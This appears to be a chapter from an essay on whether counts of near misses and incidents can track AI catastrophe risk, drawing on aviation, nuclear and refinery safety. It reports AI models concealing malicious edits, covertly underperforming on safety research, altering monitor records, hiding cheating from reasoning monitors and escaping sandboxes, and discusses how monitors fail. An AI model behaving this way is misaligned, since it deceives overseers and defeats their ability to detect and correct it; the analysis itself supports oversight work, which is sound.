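Voluntary reports are the hardest to interpret because their number is a poor guide to safety. Their content can help, though. Tamuz describes some pilots who send a terse note that they strayed from their assigned altitude, apparently just to get immunity, and others who describe a danger in detail although they broke no rule and have nothing to gain. A surge of terse notes could mean only that more pilots want immunity, whereas a surge of reports from pilots who broke no rule is much better evidence of a new danger. AI regulators could make the same comparison if they introduced a safe harbour and reports then went up.

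The mix of reports matters too. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, an analysis of 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots, found that the frequency of reports depends on the type of mistake behind the incident. Opportunities to learn were especially scarce for incidents caused by pilots' poor decisions. If AI companies are similar, their reports will describe misconfigured sandboxes more fully than wrongly dismissed alerts.

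### Is a harmless near miss good news?

Even a real increase in near misses can be interpreted in opposite ways. Sandman (2014), who advises organisations on risk communication, argues that the right interpretation depends on whether people know how often that kind of near miss turns into an accident. A safety specialist who knows that roughly one in 50 becomes an accident will see an increase as a warning. Someone who doesn't know the ratio can rationally treat each harmless event as evidence that such events rarely end badly. For example, after hearing that a tank has "almost exploded" hundreds of times, they may conclude that it wasn't that close to exploding.

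For AI catastrophes nobody knows the ratio, so there is something to this argument. But it doesn't justify as much comfort as it seems to. Suppose experts start with an opinion worth one accident in 50 near misses, and update it with the Bayesian formula used earlier for reactor accidents. After a year with 20 harmless near misses, they would put the chance that the next one becomes an accident at 1 ÷ (50 + 20), or 1 in 70. After a year with 200, they would put it at 1 in 250. If the following year has as many near misses as the last, the expected number of accidents is:

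20 × 1/70 ≈ 0.29

200 × 1/250 = 0.8

The second case has ten times as many near misses, and the coming year is nearly three times as dangerous, even though each near miss looks safer. More near misses therefore mean more danger here, but the danger rises less than proportionally.

This only works if the near misses are alike. Two hundred escape attempts that a sandbox blocked are good evidence about the sandbox, but almost no evidence about what would happen if an agent got out. A long run of near misses also doesn't make an accident "overdue", though Sandman thinks safety professionals are prone to believe it does.

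### Why a lucky escape looks like a success

In practice, people don't do this arithmetic. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports a study in which students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented the failure. They rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager who failed were significantly different.

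In a second set of studies, people who had information about near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Publishing a probability may therefore not correct the mistake, since people may accept the number and still feel that the danger is small.

In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) later studied how the description of a near miss affects people's reactions. They asked people how they would respond to an approaching hurricane. Some had heard about an earlier near miss that did no damage, some about one that came with obvious bad news, and some about neither. Those who had heard about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves. Hearing about it made them more optimistic but did not change their general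 willingness to take risks.

*Close encounters* (Dillon) distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which make people think that the system can cope, from "vulnerable" ones, which make them think about how close it came to failing. The same event can be either. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people made riskier decisions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encourages people to take precautions.

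How much it encourages them is less clear. Sandman reads this research as showing that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who haven't heard of any near miss, and the hurricane experiment fits that. If so, an alarming description mostly undoes the false comfort that a near miss creates. Sandman makes an exception for very vivid events such as Three Mile Island, which the public treated as a full accident.

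These experiments used hypothetical managers and storms, and people may be more careful when their own houses are at stake. Dillon mentions a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of evacuation decisions in South Carolina in 1996. Some residents evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state, and Hurricane Fran approached later that summer. The study found that the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to evacuate for Fran.

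Still, the way developers describe AI incidents probably matters. The false murder tip can accurately be described either as a tip that a spam filter caught or as a false statement to the police that the AI's developer didn't know about for 72 days. The NRC's rule of giving no credit to barriers that worked partly addresses this problem. AI companies can't yet score events as reliably, but they could at least state in each report what would have happened if the barrier had failed.

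Experience with accidents also seems to affect learning. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes an analysis by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of US airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from near misses when these belonged to a category already known to have caused accidents. No category of AI event has caused a catastrophe, so if AI developers learn the way airlines do, they will fix the faults that cause ordinary harms and neglect those that could cause a catastrophe.

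### Heinrich's triangle and the Texas City explosion

The idea that small events predict big ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers insurance company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. People usually draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that the proportions were fixed, so that reducing the number of accidents without injuries would also reduce the number of major injuries.

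According to Tamuz, engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have long assumed, following Heinrich, that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. The assumption is reasonable for accidents of the same kind. Someone who trips on a staircase may land on their hands or their head, so a handrail that prevents half of the trips should prevent roughly half of the deaths from tripping. But a handrail doesn't stop a chemical tank from overflowing. If a factory counts trips and overflows together, its total can fall while the risk of an explosion rises.

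Something like this happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The refinery's rate of personal injuries had been low, and managers had relied on it as a sign of safety. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and concluded that the injury rate had not accurately reflected the risk of a major accident.

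The Board also found that most start-ups of the same tower over the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressures and liquid levels. Nobody had investigated these as near misses. The refinery therefore had plenty of warnings in its operating records, but not in its injury statistics. Texas City is a strong argument for predicting explosions by studying near misses that could have led to one, rather than by counting minor injuries.

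Even on a single path, the ratio of mild to serious events can change. About a quarter of the NRC's precursors from 1969 to 1979 were significant, compared with fewer than 2% of those from 1988 to 1997. Changes in scoring probably don't explain the whole drop.

An AI index that adds up rude replies, deleted files and break-ins would have the same weakness as Texas City's injury rate. An agent's typing errors don't indicate whether it will act without its user's knowledge, yet a developer could halve the index by fixing typing errors alone. Separate counts for each path to disaster would be better, such as one for agents that act on outside systems without permission and another for criminals who get past a model's safeguards.

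### What if the disaster has no small version?

Counting by path assumes that the path produces small events before the large one. Tinsley writes that many, and possibly most, man-made disasters follow near misses. But Sandman points out that such warnings are easy to find in hindsight. It therefore isn't clear how many of those disasters anyone could have predicted.

Some AI catastrophes might come without warning. If an AI system had the goal of escaping human control and could predict that a failed attempt would get it shut down, it would have no reason to try on a small scale first. A new model can also have a dangerous ability that its predecessor lacked, as GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy network showed.

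A disaster can be new even when it combines events that have happened before. No tsunami had destroyed three reactors before Fukushima, but power cuts, failed diesel generators and floods had all happened somewhere, and event trees are designed to combine such events. The same is true of the Hugging Face breach, which followed smaller breaches of OpenAI's own controls in May and June.

This reply doesn't work for an AI system that deliberately waits for the right moment, because such a system may show none of the parts. Assessing the danger from such a system requires other evidence as well as near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers use modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. Testers can stage an apparent opportunity to escape and see whether the model takes it, but a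 model capable of waiting for the right moment may also suspect that the opportunity is a test.

Developers could find out who is right about the other paths by listing every path to serious harm that they know of, then checking each new serious incident against the list. They would have to write the list first, because hindsight will make every incident look familiar. For comparison, the NRC's models had missed 30% of non-negligible reactor precursors. If a similar or smaller share of serious AI incidents followed paths missing from the list, that would support the use of precursors. If most did, a year with few precursors would be very weak evidence that the danger was low.

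### A falling count can be bad news

A capable model might also misbehave and hide it. Suppose one model misbehaves 100 times and conceals 10 cases, so its developer finds 90. Its successor misbehaves 200 times and conceals 160, so the developer finds 40. The number of detected cases has fallen by more than half, although the misbehaviour is twice as common and much harder to detect.

There is some evidence that models have begun to do this. Claude Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make malicious code look harmless, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on some safety research, which the company's monitors mostly missed. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories can't contain a loss of control they can't detect, and that the ability to detect one hasn't kept up with what AI systems can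 do.

People who trust the warning signs more can reply that concealment is a skill, and that a model will probably fail at it many times before becoming good at it. Those failures would themselves be unusually informative near misses. In its investigation, OpenAI found only failed attempts by its agents to alter the records its monitors read. This is encouraging, but OpenAI would have been much less likely to find a successful attempt.

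Hiding an action from everybody is also difficult. An agent that breaks into a company may fool its developer's monitor and still leave traces in the company's logs, as happened at Hugging Face. Developers can therefore use incidents found by other means to check their monitors. Suppose that in one year a developer's monitors catch 90 of the 100 incidents it eventually learns about, and victims, outside researchers or network logs reveal the other ten. If the total is still 100 the next year but the monitors catch only 50, the monitors are getting worse or the models are getting better at avoiding them. If outsiders keep finding only incidents that the monitors had already caught, a falling total probably means that incidents have become less common.

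This check misses behaviour that has no outside victim. If a model quietly does worse work on safety research, no other company will complain. Developers would have to look for this, for instance by comparing the model's work on equally difficult tasks that differ only in their stated purpose.

### Training against what the monitor catches

The remaining objection is that training can make misbehaviour harder to detect, even if the model plans nothing. When a monitor catches misbehaviour, the natural response is to train the model not to repeat it. But if the training penalises only what the monitor flags, a model that misbehaves in ways the monitor can't recognise gets the same reward as one that has stopped misbehaving. Reactor engineers don't face this problem, because repairing a valve doesn't make the next fault harder to detect.

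OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker demonstrated the effect in 2025 by penalising a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning. Anyone who counted only flagged transcripts would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

Training can also remove the cause, and nobody should leave a dangerous tendency in a model just to preserve a useful statistic. But the developer needs a way to tell whether it has done so. One option is to keep a second detector that isn't used in training and works differently from the first. For example, if the first monitors an agent's reasoning, the second could examine the effects of its actions. The developer can then run both detectors on the same tasks before and after training.

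| | Main monitor flags | Second detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 60 |
| After, if the cause has gone | 5 | 4 |
| After, if only the signal has gone | 5 | 55 |

The figures are invented, but any developer that already has two ways of detecting the same behaviour could make this comparison with little extra work. The comparison is more convincing if some of the tasks are unlike anything in the training, since a model may learn to avoid the behaviour only in situations where it used to be detected.

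The second detector will also become less reliable with use. Even if the developer never trains on the detector's results, the developer will be tempted to make ten versions of a model and release the one flagged least. That selects for models that behave well, and also for models that happen to fool the detector. After a few rounds, the developer would need a new detector.
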